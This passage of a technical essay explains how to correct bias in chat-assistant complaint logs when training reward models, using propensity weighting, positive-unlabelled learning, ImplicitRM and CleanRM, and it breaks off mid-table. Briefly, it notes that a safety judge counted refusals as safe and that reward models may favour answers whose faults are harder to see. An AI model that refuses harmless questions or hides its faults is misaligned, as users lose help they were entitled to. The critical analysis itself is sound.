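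To compare tasks, the developer needs a measure of dissatisfaction that doesn't depend on complaints. The developer could ask a random sample of users whether the answer met their needs. If 20% of those with coding questions say no, and 2% of all users with coding questions complain, the propensity for coding is 0.10. If many people ignore the survey, it has its own selection bias, which reminders or a small payment could reduce.

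Joachims and colleagues suggest that their method would also work for star ratings of films, where users choose what to rate. Ratings are easier because satisfied users leave them too, so the developer can see who responded and model that choice directly. With a complaint log, the developer can detect a user's disposition to complain only if that user was also dissatisfied.

Weighting by 1/a(x) recovers the number of dissatisfied users, so it misses errors users didn't notice. In the earlier example, 150 errors led to about 5 complaints. To recover all 150, the developer would need the probability that a user both notices an error and complains, which is about 5/150, or 0.033.

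### Two groups with the same quality

Suppose a log contains two groups of 1,000 responses each, and users were dissatisfied with 20% of the responses in each group. The propensity is 0.10 in the first group, perhaps because the task is coding, and 0.01 in the second. The first group receives about 20 complaints and the second about 2, so a developer who trusts the raw counts will think the second group is ten times better.

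Weighting counts each complaint in the first group 10 times and each complaint in the second group 100 times. On average, this gives the true count of 200 dissatisfied users in each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users | 200 | 200 |
| Complaint propensity | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Expected complaints | 20 | 2 |
| Weight of each complaint | 10 | 100 |
| Average weighted total | 200 | 200 |
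| Standard deviation of the weighted total | 44 | 141 |

The standard deviation measures how far the total typically is from its average. With n responses it is the square root of n(d/a − d²), so it grows as the propensity falls. The second group's total can only be a multiple of 100. There is a 14% chance that nobody complains, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 14% chance of four or more complaints, which gives at least 400. To estimate d as precisely as in the first group, the developer would need about ten times as many responses.

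These large weights are also a problem for a reward model trained on individual responses. If one user in the second group complains about an answer that happens to contain a table, that complaint counts as much as ten from the first group, and the model may learn to give lower scores to answers with tables.

### Clipping the weights

The simplest way to limit the variance is clipping, which sets a floor τ under the propensities, so the weight becomes 1/max(a, τ). In the two-group example, a floor of 0.02 leaves the first group's weight unchanged and lowers the second's from 100 to 50.

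| Floor | Average total in the second group | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 141 | 141 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 71 | 122 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 28 | 162 |

The typical error (the root mean square) combines the random variation with the distance between the average and the true value of 200. A floor of 0.02 lowers this error slightly, but a floor of 0.05 raises it above the error without clipping. Clipping also favours the second group, which rarely complains. With a floor of 0.02, that group looks twice as good as the first, however much data is collected.

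The floor should therefore fall as the log grows. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2022) sets it at 10/√N in some simulations, where N is the number of displayed rankings. This gives a floor of 0.1 for 10,000 rankings and 0.01 for a million. Oosterhuis notes that clipping often reduces variance by much more than it increases bias, and that most search researchers use it. As a result, methods that are unbiased in theory are often biased in practice.

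### Doubly robust estimation

A developer can also reduce the variance by starting from a prediction. Suppose that a model, perhaps trained on a few thousand responses that reviewers have checked, predicts a dissatisfaction rate d̂(x) for each response. If the log showed which users were disposed to complain (A = 1), the developer could use

d̂(x) + (A / a(x)) × (D − d̂(x)).

This method takes the prediction and adds a weighted correction for each user whose reaction is known. Statisticians call it doubly robust because its average is right if either the propensity or the prediction is right.

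The log doesn't show A for silent users, just as a click log doesn't show whether someone examined an unclicked result. Oosterhuis gets around this by comparing the clicks with the number that the prediction implies. Carried over to complaints, with w = max(a, τ) as the clipped propensity, his estimate becomes

d̂(x) + (C − a(x)d̂(x)) / w.

Without clipping, w equals a(x), so the prediction cancels and leaves only C/a(x). Prediction therefore makes no difference for a response that one user sees under one known propensity. Oosterhuis points out the same limit for a search engine that always shows the same ranking.

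When weights are clipped, the prediction can replace the part of the total that the floor removes. In the second group, with a floor of 0.02, each response contributes 50C + 0.5d̂. If the prediction is correct at 0.2, the average total is 200 and the standard deviation is 71, compared with 141 for weighting without clipping. Even a poor prediction of 0.1 gives an average total of 150, compared with 100 from clipping alone. Oosterhuis proved more generally that if the assumed click behaviour is correct and every prediction lies between zero and twice the true value, his method has no more bias or variance than weighting.

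In his simulations of a search engine that displayed five results at a time, the doubly robust method needed fewer than a million interactions to match what weighting achieved with a billion. But the engine varied its rankings at random, so the same result appeared at several ranks. A chat assistant rarely gives the same response twice, so its developer should expect a smaller gain.

A good prediction also can't make up for a wrong value of a(x). Oosterhuis's method requires either a correct prediction or knowledge of how often the engine placed each result at each rank. In both cases, it also requires knowledge of how users behave at each rank, which corresponds to a(x).

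### Why silence needs its own weight

Weighted clicks are enough to estimate the quality of a ranking, but training a ranker on them also uses unclicked results. A result's rank depends on how many other results score higher. This number changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, so training replaces it with a smooth loss that compares pairs of clicked and unclicked results.

*Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) shows that this reintroduces bias. Some unclicked results are relevant but went unseen, and training lowers their scores as if users had rejected them. A pair of relevant results adds the same amount to the exact measure whichever comes first, but such pairs distort the scores under the smooth loss.

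Their correction, propensity ratio scoring, gives each pair the weight

propensity of the unclicked result / propensity of the clicked result.

If users examine rank k with probability 1/k, a click at rank 4 has a weight of 4 when compared with an unclicked result at rank 1, which the user certainly saw, but only 0.4 when compared with one at rank 10. Ordinary inverse weighting would use 4 in both cases. The correction is approximate because the ideal weight is the probability that the user saw a result given that they did not click it, which also depends on relevance.

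The ratios can be very large if the original ranker was poor, because relevant results near the bottom then receive clicks while irrelevant ones at the top do not. These few pairs could lead a new ranker to reverse the old order. Wang and colleagues therefore capped the ratio at 1 in their experiments.

With 128,000 simulated clicks on the Yahoo data, their ranker scored 0.626 on nDCG@10. The best competing method, which used the same type of ranker but weighted the unclicked results in a less principled way, scored 0.617. Tests on Gmail search logs also showed a small improvement. When position bias was strong, correcting only the unclicked results worked better than correcting only the clicks. This suggests that misreading the absence of a signal can do more harm than leaving the signals unweighted.

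In a complaint log, the corresponding pair is a response that drew a complaint and one that didn't, ideally to the same prompt. The pair's weight is a(response without a complaint) / a(response with a complaint). If the response with a complaint comes from the second group (a = 0.01) and the other from the first (a = 0.10), the weight is 10, which a cap would reduce to 1. If the groups are reversed, the weight is only 0.1, because silence is weak evidence of quality where hardly anyone complains.

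### Subtracting false complaints

The examination hypothesis assumes that users never click on irrelevant results. Joachims and colleagues showed that such clicks don't change which ranking is best if users are equally likely to make this mistake at every rank, because every result's score then includes the same constant after weighting.

But people trust search engines, so they are more likely to click on an irrelevant result if it is near the top. Oosterhuis based his simulated click rates on an earlier study of real users. At rank 1, users clicked on 65% of the irrelevant results and all the relevant ones. At rank 5, they clicked on 8% of the irrelevant results and 60% of the relevant ones.

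Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that no set of weights can correct for this. They write the click probability at rank k as

P(click) = α_k × P(relevant) + β_k,

where β_k is the click rate for irrelevant results and α_k is how much relevance adds to it. Take two equally relevant results at ranks 1 and 2, and let g be their probability of being relevant. For weights 1/w₁ and 1/w₂ to score them equally, we need

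(α₁g + β₁) / w₁ = (α₂g + β₂) / w₂.

Nobody knows g in advance, so this has to hold for every value of g, which requires β₁/α₁ = β₂/α₂. With Oosterhuis's click rates, β/α is 1.9 at rank 1 and 0.15 at rank 5.

The affine correction subtracts β_k from each click value c, which is 1 or 0, and then divides by α_k. The corrected value, (c − β_k)/α_k, averages exactly P(relevant). An unclicked result gets a negative score, which is most negative where users click most carelessly.

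Vardasbi and colleagues compared the methods on up to 8 million simulated clicks. With more than a million, the affine correction beat the other methods in every setting, and under mild position bias it performed nearly as well as a ranker trained on the true relevance. With fewer clicks, it did about as well as the others or slightly worse. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) reports that, in simulations with both kinds of bias, methods that corrected only for what users had seen produced worse rankings than methods that also allowed for misplaced trust.

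The complaint rate with false complaints, P(C) = f + d(a − f), has the same form, with f in place of β and a − f in place of α. Solving for d gives

d = (P(C) − f) / (a − f).

In the earlier example, with d = 0.3, a = 0.05 and f = 0.01, the complaint rate was 2.2%. Weighting alone estimates d as 0.022/0.05 = 0.44, which is far too high. The affine correction gives the correct value, 0.012/0.04 = 0.3. To apply it to single responses, a developer counts each complaint as (1 − f)/(a − f), here 24.75, and each silence as −f/(a − f), here −0.25.

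The effect is worse when propensities differ. Suppose one in 200 satisfied users in each group of the earlier example complains by accident, so f = 0.005.

| | First group (a = 0.10) | Second group (a = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Estimate of d without correction | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Estimate of d from weighting | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Estimate of d from the affine correction | 0.20 | 0.20 |
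| Standard deviation of the corrected total | 51 | 488 |

Raw counts make the second group look four times better than the first. Weighting makes it look two and a half times worse, because it multiplies every complaint in that group by 100 and most of those complaints are accidents. The affine correction is right on average, but with 1,000 responses its total for the second group is 200, give or take 488, which is too imprecise to be useful.

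The result is also very sensitive to f. If the developer believes f is 0.004, the second group's estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and at 0.006 it drops to zero. Vardasbi and colleagues found something similar in search, where an accurate β seemed to matter more than an accurate α. When a equals f, the formula divides by zero. When f is larger than a, each complaint correctly lowers the estimate of d.

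### What the correction assumes

Weighting cannot recover complaints that users had no chance to make. A search engine that shows five results will never record a click on the sixth, however relevant it is. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) calls this item-selection bias and separates it from position bias, because some methods that correct for position fail when certain results never appear. Similarly, people who use a model through another company's software may have no button for complaints. If so, their propensity to complain is zero, and the developer can learn about them from other users' complaints only if the two groups react alike.

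The propensities also have to be right, at least relative to each other. In the second group, where a is 0.01, a developer who believes it is 0.02 will estimate 100 dissatisfied users, with a standard deviation of 71, and one who believes it is 0.005 will estimate 400, with a standard deviation of 283. Underestimating a small propensity is worse because it inflates both the estimate and the noise. Joachims and colleagues found in simulations that weighting still helped when they overestimated the small propensities but could do harm when they underestimated them.

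Correct propensities don't guarantee a good result either. *To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) gave weighted rankers the true propensities and compared them with methods that learn by showing users slightly altered rankings. Weighting gave the best rankings when clicks had little bias or noise. When clicks were very noisy, it could make the results worse for users, and the other methods were more reliable.

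The hardest condition to meet is that nothing outside the data affects both how good a response is and how likely the user is to complain. Suppose that half of the users are novices, who are dissatisfied 10% of the time (d = 0.1) and report 2% of bad answers (a = 0.02), and half are experts, with d = 0.4 and a = 0.10. The log doesn't record which group a user belongs to. Overall, 25% of users are dissatisfied and 2.1% complain. A developer who knows only that users would report 6% of bad answers on average will estimate d as 0.021/0.06, or 35%. The correct propensity is 8.4%, because most of the dissatisfied users are experts, who complain more.

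In search, the user's opinion of a result doesn't influence where it appears on the page, but in a chat, the fault that makes a user dissatisfied also affects whether they complain. For example, two coding answers might each leave 30% of users dissatisfied, one because of a minor fault that 2% of those users report, and the other because of a glaring fault that 10% report. If the developer uses a propensity of 0.05 for all coding tasks, the estimated dissatisfaction rates are 12% and 60%. When the glaring fault is also more serious, the reward model still ranks the answers sensibly. When it is only easier to see, the reward model favours answers whose faults are harder to notice, and collecting more data from the same users would not change the estimates.

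## Can silence be treated as an unlabelled case instead of approval?

A developer can weight complaints to estimate how many users were dissatisfied with a group of responses. Training a model to score single responses also requires examples of satisfied users, and a complaint log contains no certain ones. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning treats the silent cases as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad responses, whereas the naive method labels them all "good".

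### Learning from one labelled class

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes medical records as a typical source of such data. A record lists the diseases doctors have diagnosed, but a patient not diagnosed with diabetes may still have it. The learner gets some certain cases of diabetes and many patients who may or may not have the disease.

"Positive" here means the labelled class, which in a complaint log is the bad responses. Most methods for learning from user signals assume that the labelled responses are the good ones, because researchers designed these methods for clicks or copies. The same formulas apply to complaints, but the errors change direction. A developer who treats uncopied responses as bad will underrate good responses that people seldom copy, while one who treats responses without complaints as good will overrate bad responses that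 people seldom complain about. A policy trained on those inflated scores will produce more of these bad responses.

### An unbiased estimate of the loss

Let d̂(x) be the model's estimate of the dissatisfaction rate. Its loss on a response is ℓ₁ = −log d̂(x) if the user was dissatisfied and ℓ₀ = −log(1 − d̂(x)) if the user was satisfied. Let π be the share of all users who are dissatisfied, which statisticians call the class prior. The developer wants to minimise

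R = π × E_dis[ℓ₁] + (1 − π) × E_sat[ℓ₀],

where E_dis and E_sat are averages over dissatisfied and satisfied users. The log has no sample of users known to be satisfied, so the last term looks impossible to estimate. But the log as a whole is a mixture of the two groups:

E_all[ℓ₀] = π × E_dis[ℓ₀] + (1 − π) × E_sat[ℓ₀].

Solving this for the last term and substituting it into R gives

R = π × E_dis[ℓ₁] + E_all[ℓ₀] − π × E_dis[ℓ₀].

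If complaints are a random sample of dissatisfaction, the developer can estimate both E_dis terms from the complaints and E_all from the whole log.

*Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) introduced the first version of this estimator, which required a loss for which ℓ₁ + ℓ₀ = 1. The formula then simplifies to 2π × E_dis[ℓ₁] + E_all[ℓ₀] − π, so the developer can train an ordinary classifier with adjusted weights to separate complaints from the rest. But no such loss is convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution. The general form above, from *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), also works with the logarithmic loss, which is convex for simple linear models.

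Suppose that 1,000 responses have d = 0.3 and a = 0.05, and draw 15 complaints. Multiplying R by 1,000 shows what each response contributes:

- a complaint adds 20ℓ₁ − 19ℓ₀, and
- a silence adds ℓ₀.

Each complaint represents 20 dissatisfied users, 19 of whom stayed silent. The sum counts every silent user as satisfied, and the −19ℓ₀ term cancels this error for those 19.

A developer can easily misapply the formula by using only the silent cases for E_all. The standard derivation assumes that the unlabelled sample comes from the whole population, but silent users are more satisfied than users overall. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that this mismatch biases the estimate. If 30% of all users are dissatisfied, the difference is small with a = 0.05, where 28.9% of silent users are dissatisfied, but large with a = 0.9, where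 only 4.1% are. Including the complaints in E_all removes the bias.

### Keeping the estimate above zero

The negative weight is a problem when the model is flexible enough to memorise the complaints. If d̂ = 0.99 for a response with a complaint, that response contributes 20 × 0.01 − 19 × 4.61, or about −87. As d̂ approaches 1, the contribution falls without limit. The model can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain about 15 responses, without learning anything about the other 985.

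The fix in Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, starts from the fact that the last two terms of R together estimate (1 − π) × E_sat[ℓ₀]. A loss on satisfied users cannot be negative, so the estimate shouldn't be either:

R₊ = π × E_dis[ℓ₁] + max(0, E_all[ℓ₀] − π × E_dis[ℓ₀]).

The algorithm checks the second part on each small batch of training data. If it has fallen too far below zero, the algorithm takes a step that raises it, which partly undoes the memorisation.

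Kiryo and colleagues tested this on telling even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. When they trained a neural network with the unbiased estimator, its training loss kept falling and went negative, while its error on new digits stopped improving and then rose. The non-negative version ended with the lowest error, below even that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits with correct labels. Taking the maximum biases the estimate slightly upward, but Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

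Newer work still builds on both estimators. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative version to data where positive examples are rare and some are hard to distinguish from negative ones, as complaints about subtle faults would be.

### Where the class prior comes from

Both estimators need π. When a is uniform, the complaint rate is πa, so knowing π is equivalent to knowing a. If 30% of users are dissatisfied but a developer believes only 15% are, the developer will give each complaint a weight of 10 instead of 20, and the estimates will be half as high as they should be.

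A survey of randomly chosen users would provide a value for π, the share of answers that leave users dissatisfied. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016), in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, estimate π from the unlabelled data and a sample of positive examples, but any method of this kind needs an extra assumption. For example, the developer might assume that answers that break off in mid-sentence dissatisfy everyone. If 5% of such answers draw complaints, then a, the share of dissatisfied users who complain, is 0.05, and an overall complaint rate of 1.5% implies π = 0.3.

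If a really is uniform, though, PU learning mainly corrects the level of a reward model's scores. The naive classifier already ranks responses correctly in that case, and Bekker and Davis point out that dividing its output by a gives the right probabilities. The correction would matter to a developer who wants to add the score to other rewards or compare it with a fixed threshold, but not to one who only wants to know which of two answers is better.

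### Why complaints are not a random sample

The "selected completely at random" assumption holds that every positive example has the same chance of being labelled. It is reasonable when researchers collect the labelled examples themselves. Complaints violate it because users report a crash more readily than a wrong date, so complaint logs over-represent visible faults.

In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 responses both have 20% dissatisfaction, but their complaint propensities are 0.10 and 0.01, so they draw about 22 complaints in total. Given the correct π of 0.2, the unbiased estimator weights each complaint by 18.2 to account for all 400 dissatisfied users. It attributes about 364 of them to the first group and 36 to the second. The total is right, but the second group's estimated dissatisfaction rate is still about a tenth of the first's.

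Bekker and Davis describe a case in which a varying propensity does not harm the ranking. Positive examples that closely resemble negative ones may be less likely to receive a label, just as doctors more often miss a disease with few symptoms. If a depends only on d and rises with it, the product a × d also rises with d, and even the naive classifier ranks responses correctly. This would hold if users complained more only because answers were worse. It fails when the task, the interface or the visibility of a fault also affects whether they complain.

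To handle the general case, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, replace the uniform weight with one for each response. A complaint adds

(1/a(x)) × ℓ₁ − (1/a(x) − 1) × ℓ₀,

and a silence still adds ℓ₀. The average for a response is d(x)ℓ₁ + (1 − d(x))ℓ₀, which is the loss the developer would compute if every user revealed whether they were satisfied. In the two-group example, complaints in the first group get weights of 10 and −9, and those in the second get 100 and −99, so both groups come out at 20%. This is inverse propensity weighting with an added term that corrects the silent cases.

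When a(x) is unknown, Bekker and colleagues estimate it together with d(x). They assume that the propensity a(x) depends on fewer features than dissatisfaction does, because otherwise any silence could be explained by either a low propensity to complain or a low chance of dissatisfaction. For complaints, a(x) might depend on the interface and the type of task but not on the wording of the answer.

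They tested this on eight public datasets, to which they added features that controlled the chance of labelling, between 0.2 and 0.8. The joint method did significantly better than the naive classifier and two methods that assumed a uniform chance. The naive classifier sometimes beat the uniform methods. In these tests, the features that controlled labelling were known, and even the lowest labelling chance, 0.2, was four times as high as an a of 0.05.

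### How ImplicitRM divides up the silent cases

ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues developed for signs of approval such as copying, applies the same idea to reward models. One small neural network estimates whether the user is satisfied, and another whether the user is disposed to act. Both take their input from a large language model that stays fixed during training. For complaints, the first network outputs d̂(x), the second outputs â(x), and the reward is 1 − d̂(x).

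ImplicitRM divides logged responses among four groups, one for each combination of satisfaction and disposition to complain. A complaint certainly belongs to the group that is dissatisfied and disposed to complain. Because a silence cannot belong to that group, ImplicitRM divides it among the other three according to the current estimates. The last column uses d̂ = 0.3 and â = 0.05.

| Group | Weight after a silence | Example |
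|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied, disposed to complain | 0 | 0 |
| Dissatisfied, lets it pass | d̂(1 − â) / (1 − d̂â) | 0.289 |
| Satisfied, would have complained | (1 − d̂)â / (1 − d̂â) | 0.036 |
| Satisfied, would have let it pass | (1 − d̂)(1 − â) / (1 − d̂â) | 0.675 |

The second row is the probability of dissatisfaction given silence, so ImplicitRM treats each silence as 28.9% of a bad response and 71.1% of a good one. Let w_D be the total weight on the two dissatisfied groups and w_A the total on the two groups disposed to complain. Both are 1 after a complaint. After a silence in the example, w_D = 0.289 and w_A = 0.036. The two networks then minimise

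loss for d̂ = −w_D log d̂ − (1 − w_D) log(1 − d̂)

loss for â = −w_A log â − (1 − w_A) log(1 − â).

For each batch of responses, ImplicitRM

1. computes d̂ and â with the current networks,
2. calculates the group weights,
3. holds those weights fixed, so that the networks can't lower their losses by changing them, and
4. adjusts each network to reduce its own loss.

The next batch starts with the new estimates. Suppose that 1,000 similar responses drew 15 complaints and the first guess is d̂ = 0.5 and â = 0.1, which implies 50 complaints. After a silence, w_D is 0.474 and w_A is 0.053. Averaged over all 1,000 responses, including the complaints, they become 0.482 and 0.067, and the networks move towards these values. If the networks fully reached the new values each time, the estimates would settle near 0.46 and 0.032. Their product matches the complaint rate of 1.5%, but so do the products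 of other pairs, such as 0.3 and 0.05.

Wang and colleagues prove that the satisfaction loss is unbiased if the group weights equal the true probabilities. The weights come from the networks being trained, so this condition holds only once the networks are already right. The joint method of Bekker and colleagues gives silent cases the same weight, and they caution that minimising such an expected loss directly differs from minimising the true loss. A model that predicted "positive" for every case, meaning "dissatisfied" in a complaint log, would get a perfect score on the expected loss. Step 3 keeps training from pushing the networks directly towards this solution. If good and bad cases overlap, Bekker and colleagues advise using the joint method to estimate the propensities and then retraining the classifier with the unbiased weighted loss.

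ImplicitRM also assumes that there are no false signals. Wang and colleagues mention misclicks as a problem for later work.

### Tests on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues used three public datasets with explicit ratings rather than real user logs: helpfulness scores in HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall scores in UltraFeedback, and the severity of possible harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each set of ratings at the median into good and bad, hid all the bad labels and some of the good ones, and trained reward models on the rest. The test data kept their true labels.

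The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Unbiased PU estimator | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
| Non-negative PU estimator | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| SelectMix (a method for noisy labels) | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
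| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain propensity weighting did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer and barely better on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods are designed for data with both good and bad ratings, so they had to count unlabelled responses as bad. On these two datasets, the non-negative estimator from 2017 achieved most of ImplicitRM's gain over the naive method. ImplicitRM had the highest R² throughout, but SelectMix had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

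The simulation was also easier than a real log because whether a simulated user acted depended only on the true label. Every good response therefore had the same chance of a recorded approval, which is the assumption ImplicitRM was designed to avoid. So the results don't show how well it works when the chance of feedback varies between coding and poetry, or between glaring and subtle faults.

Under uniform labelling, R² may also understate how well the naive method ranks responses. If half the responses in a test set are good, a model that outputs 0.1 for every good response and 0 for every bad one ranks them perfectly, but its R² is −0.62 because 0.1 is far from the target of 1. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, the R² gap between ImplicitRM and the naive method shrank from about 0.65 when 10% of good responses had a recorded approval to 0.10 when 90% did. Much of the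 gap at 10% could come from the naive method's scores being too low overall, rather than from worse ranking.

Real propensities may be well below 10%. In the sessions that Hong and colleagues searched, users pressed the dislike button in about 0.16% of cases. If users were dissatisfied in 10% of all cases, a dissatisfied user's propensity to press the button would be about 1.6%.

### What the ablations leave open

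Wang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of ImplicitRM. One gave no weight to the possibility that an unlabelled response was good, and the other froze the network that estimates propensities. Their text and table are inconsistent about which version produced which scores, but both versions did worse than the full method.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
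| Full ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |
| Better of the two reduced versions | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| Worse of the two reduced versions | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |

The first version's score is puzzling. If no unlabelled response can be good, w is 1 for every labelled response and 0 for every unlabelled one, which makes the satisfaction loss identical to the naive method's. Yet both reduced versions scored far above the naive method. Either the experiment differed from its description, or something else, such as tuning, accounts for part of ImplicitRM's advantage.

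Wang and colleagues interpret the drop after freezing the propensity network as evidence that propensities varied between responses. But their simulation gave all good responses the same propensity. A frozen network could also do badly because its fixed values were wrong.

The default language model in these tests, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, was already a reward model, so ImplicitRM only trained small networks on top of a system that had learned to score answers from explicit preferences. But ImplicitRM also improved on the naive method with general-purpose models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² rose from 0.479 to 0.755 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.422 to 0.689 with the older LLaMA2-7B.

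### Effects on a policy's safety

To test whether better reward models led to better policies, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the simulated PKU-SafeRLHF feedback and used them to adjust two small chat models over 20 training steps. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged whether the policies' answers to harmful requests were safe. These are the shares of safe answers for Qwen2.5-7B on three test sets.

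| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| SelectMix | 90.3% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |

Qwen3-4B improved similarly, for example from 90.8% to 98.2% on HarmBench. These results are better evidence than R² that ImplicitRM improved the ranking. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards, so rewards that were ten times too low but otherwise correct would have had almost the same effect as correctly scaled ones.

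But the judge counted refusals as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%, even though users of a real assistant would complain about many of those refusals. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether the policies still answered harmless questions.

### Adding false complaints to the loss

PU learning allows for dissatisfied users who stay silent but not for satisfied users who complain by accident. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a reward-modelling method for feedback that is both noisy and selective. Its noise-corrected loss adjusts for feedback that doesn't match what users thought, and its propensity weights adjust for differences in how likely a response is to get any feedback.

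A partly overlapping team, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, write out a noise-corrected loss of this kind. For complaints, the two error rates are 1 − a, the chance that a dissatisfied user appears satisfied, and f, the chance that a satisfied user appears dissatisfied. The corrected losses are

- after a complaint, [(1 − f)ℓ₁ − (1 − a)ℓ₀] / (a − f), and
- after a silence, [aℓ₀ − fℓ₁] / (a − f).

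With a = 0.05 and f = 0.01, a complaint adds 24.75ℓ₁ − 23.75ℓ₀ and a silence adds 1.25ℓ₀ − 0.25ℓ₁. The weights on ℓ₁ are the same as in the affine correction from search. If f is zero, the formulas reduce to those of Bekker and colleagues. As before, the correction does not work when a equals f.

Pan and colleagues note that when error rates differ from one response to the next, it is generally impossible to estimate them from feedback alone. CleanRM therefore also uses a small set of responses with reliable labels, such as those from expert reviewers. A network estimates error rates for each response, and the method uses them to correct the noisy labels. It then adjusts the network until the corrected labels agree with the reliable labels of similar responses. This step uses optimal transport, which measures the least total change needed to turn one collection of data into another.

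In tests on the same three datasets, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training data as reliable labels and flipped some of the other labels, with a probability that varied between responses. Their experiment was a harder test of varying error rates than ImplicitRM's. Compared with the naive method, their method raised R² from −0.187 to 0.343 on HelpSteer, from 0.383 to 0.483 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.652 to 0.803 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A version with a single error rate for all responses reached only 0.100, 0.423 and 0.689. On UltraFeedback, about 60% of the reliable labels gave nearly the full benefit.

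A complaint log is much noisier than these datasets. When Pan and colleagues varied the amount of noise, they flipped between 5% and 20% of labels on average. If only 5% of dissatisfied users complain (a = 0.05), treating silence as approval mislabels the other 95%, so a developer would need to test the method at that level before relying on it.

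## When can the data not separate good answers from quiet users?

To correct a complaint log, a developer needs the complaint propensity a(x). ImplicitRM tries to learn both a(x) and the dissatisfaction rate d(x) from the log. But the log shows only the complaint rate, which is the product a(x)d(x). Many different values of d(x) fit even an unlimited log equally well, so d(x) is not identifiable without an extra assumption or another source of data.

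### One complaint rate, many explanations

Suppose 2% of users complain about a response. Perhaps 40% were dissatisfied and 5% of those complained (d = 0.4, a = 0.05), or perhaps 10% were dissatisfied and 20% of those complained (d = 0.1, a = 0.2). The log records only whether each user complained, so adding more users makes the 2% estimate more precise but doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

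The log doesn't settle which of two responses is better either. Suppose that a second response has a complaint rate of 1%.

| | First response (2% complain) | Second response (1% complain) | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation | d = 0.4, a = 0.05 | d = 0.2, a = 0.05 | Second |
| Another explanation | d = 0.1, a = 0.2 | d = 0.5, a = 0.02 | First |

If no response has a complaint rate above 3%, the developer could assign the responses any dissatisfaction rates between 3% and 100%, in any order, and still find propensities to complain that reproduce the log exactly.

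Statisticians call such data missing not at random. If data are missing at random, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself, once we account for what the records show. For example, older people might skip a survey question about income more often, while people of the same age skip it equally often whatever they earn. In a complaint log, whether D is missing depends on D itself, because a dissatisfied user reveals it with probability a and a satisfied user never does, apart from false complaints.

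Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions under which paired comparisons identify the difference in reward between two responses. One is that the recorded label is the user's real preference between the texts they saw. Silence doesn't meet this condition, because the log has the same entry for a user who liked the response and one who didn't report a fault. The other conditions are that every combination of texts has some chance of appearing, and that no hidden factor affects both what users see and how they judge it.

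### Why ImplicitRM can settle on a wrong answer

ImplicitRM divides each silence among three groups according to its current estimates, d̂ and â, and then moves the estimates towards the resulting averages. Take many similar responses with a true complaint rate of c. Each complaint counts fully as a dissatisfied user and each silence counts partly, so the average weight on dissatisfaction is

c + (1 − c) × d̂(1 − â) / (1 − d̂â).

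Subtracting d̂ gives the change in that estimate, and the same steps give the change in â:

change in d̂ = (1 − d̂) × (c − d̂â) / (1 − d̂â)

change in â = (1 − â) × (c − d̂â) / (1 − d̂â).

Both changes contain the factor c − d̂â, the actual complaint rate minus the predicted one, so both are zero when the product d̂â equals c. Every pair of estimates with that product is therefore a fixed point, where the updates stop. The table shows this for c = 0.02.

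| | d̂ = 0.4, â = 0.05 | d̂ = 0.1, â = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on dissatisfaction after a silence | 0.388 | 0.082 |
| Average weight, including complaints | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Weight on the disposition to complain after a silence | 0.031 | 0.184 |
| Average weight, including complaints | 0.05 | 0.20 |

These formulas omit a small smoothing constant that Wang and colleagues add to the weight of each silent group. The constant pushes the three groups towards equal size, so if it broke a tie, the result would come from the constant rather than from evidence about users.

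The starting guess decides where the updates stop. A full update multiplies 1 − d̂ and 1 − â by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. With a complaint rate of 2%, three starting guesses lead to three different answers:

| Starting guess | Final estimate of d | Final estimate of a |
|---|---|---|
| d̂ = 0.5, â = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.043 |
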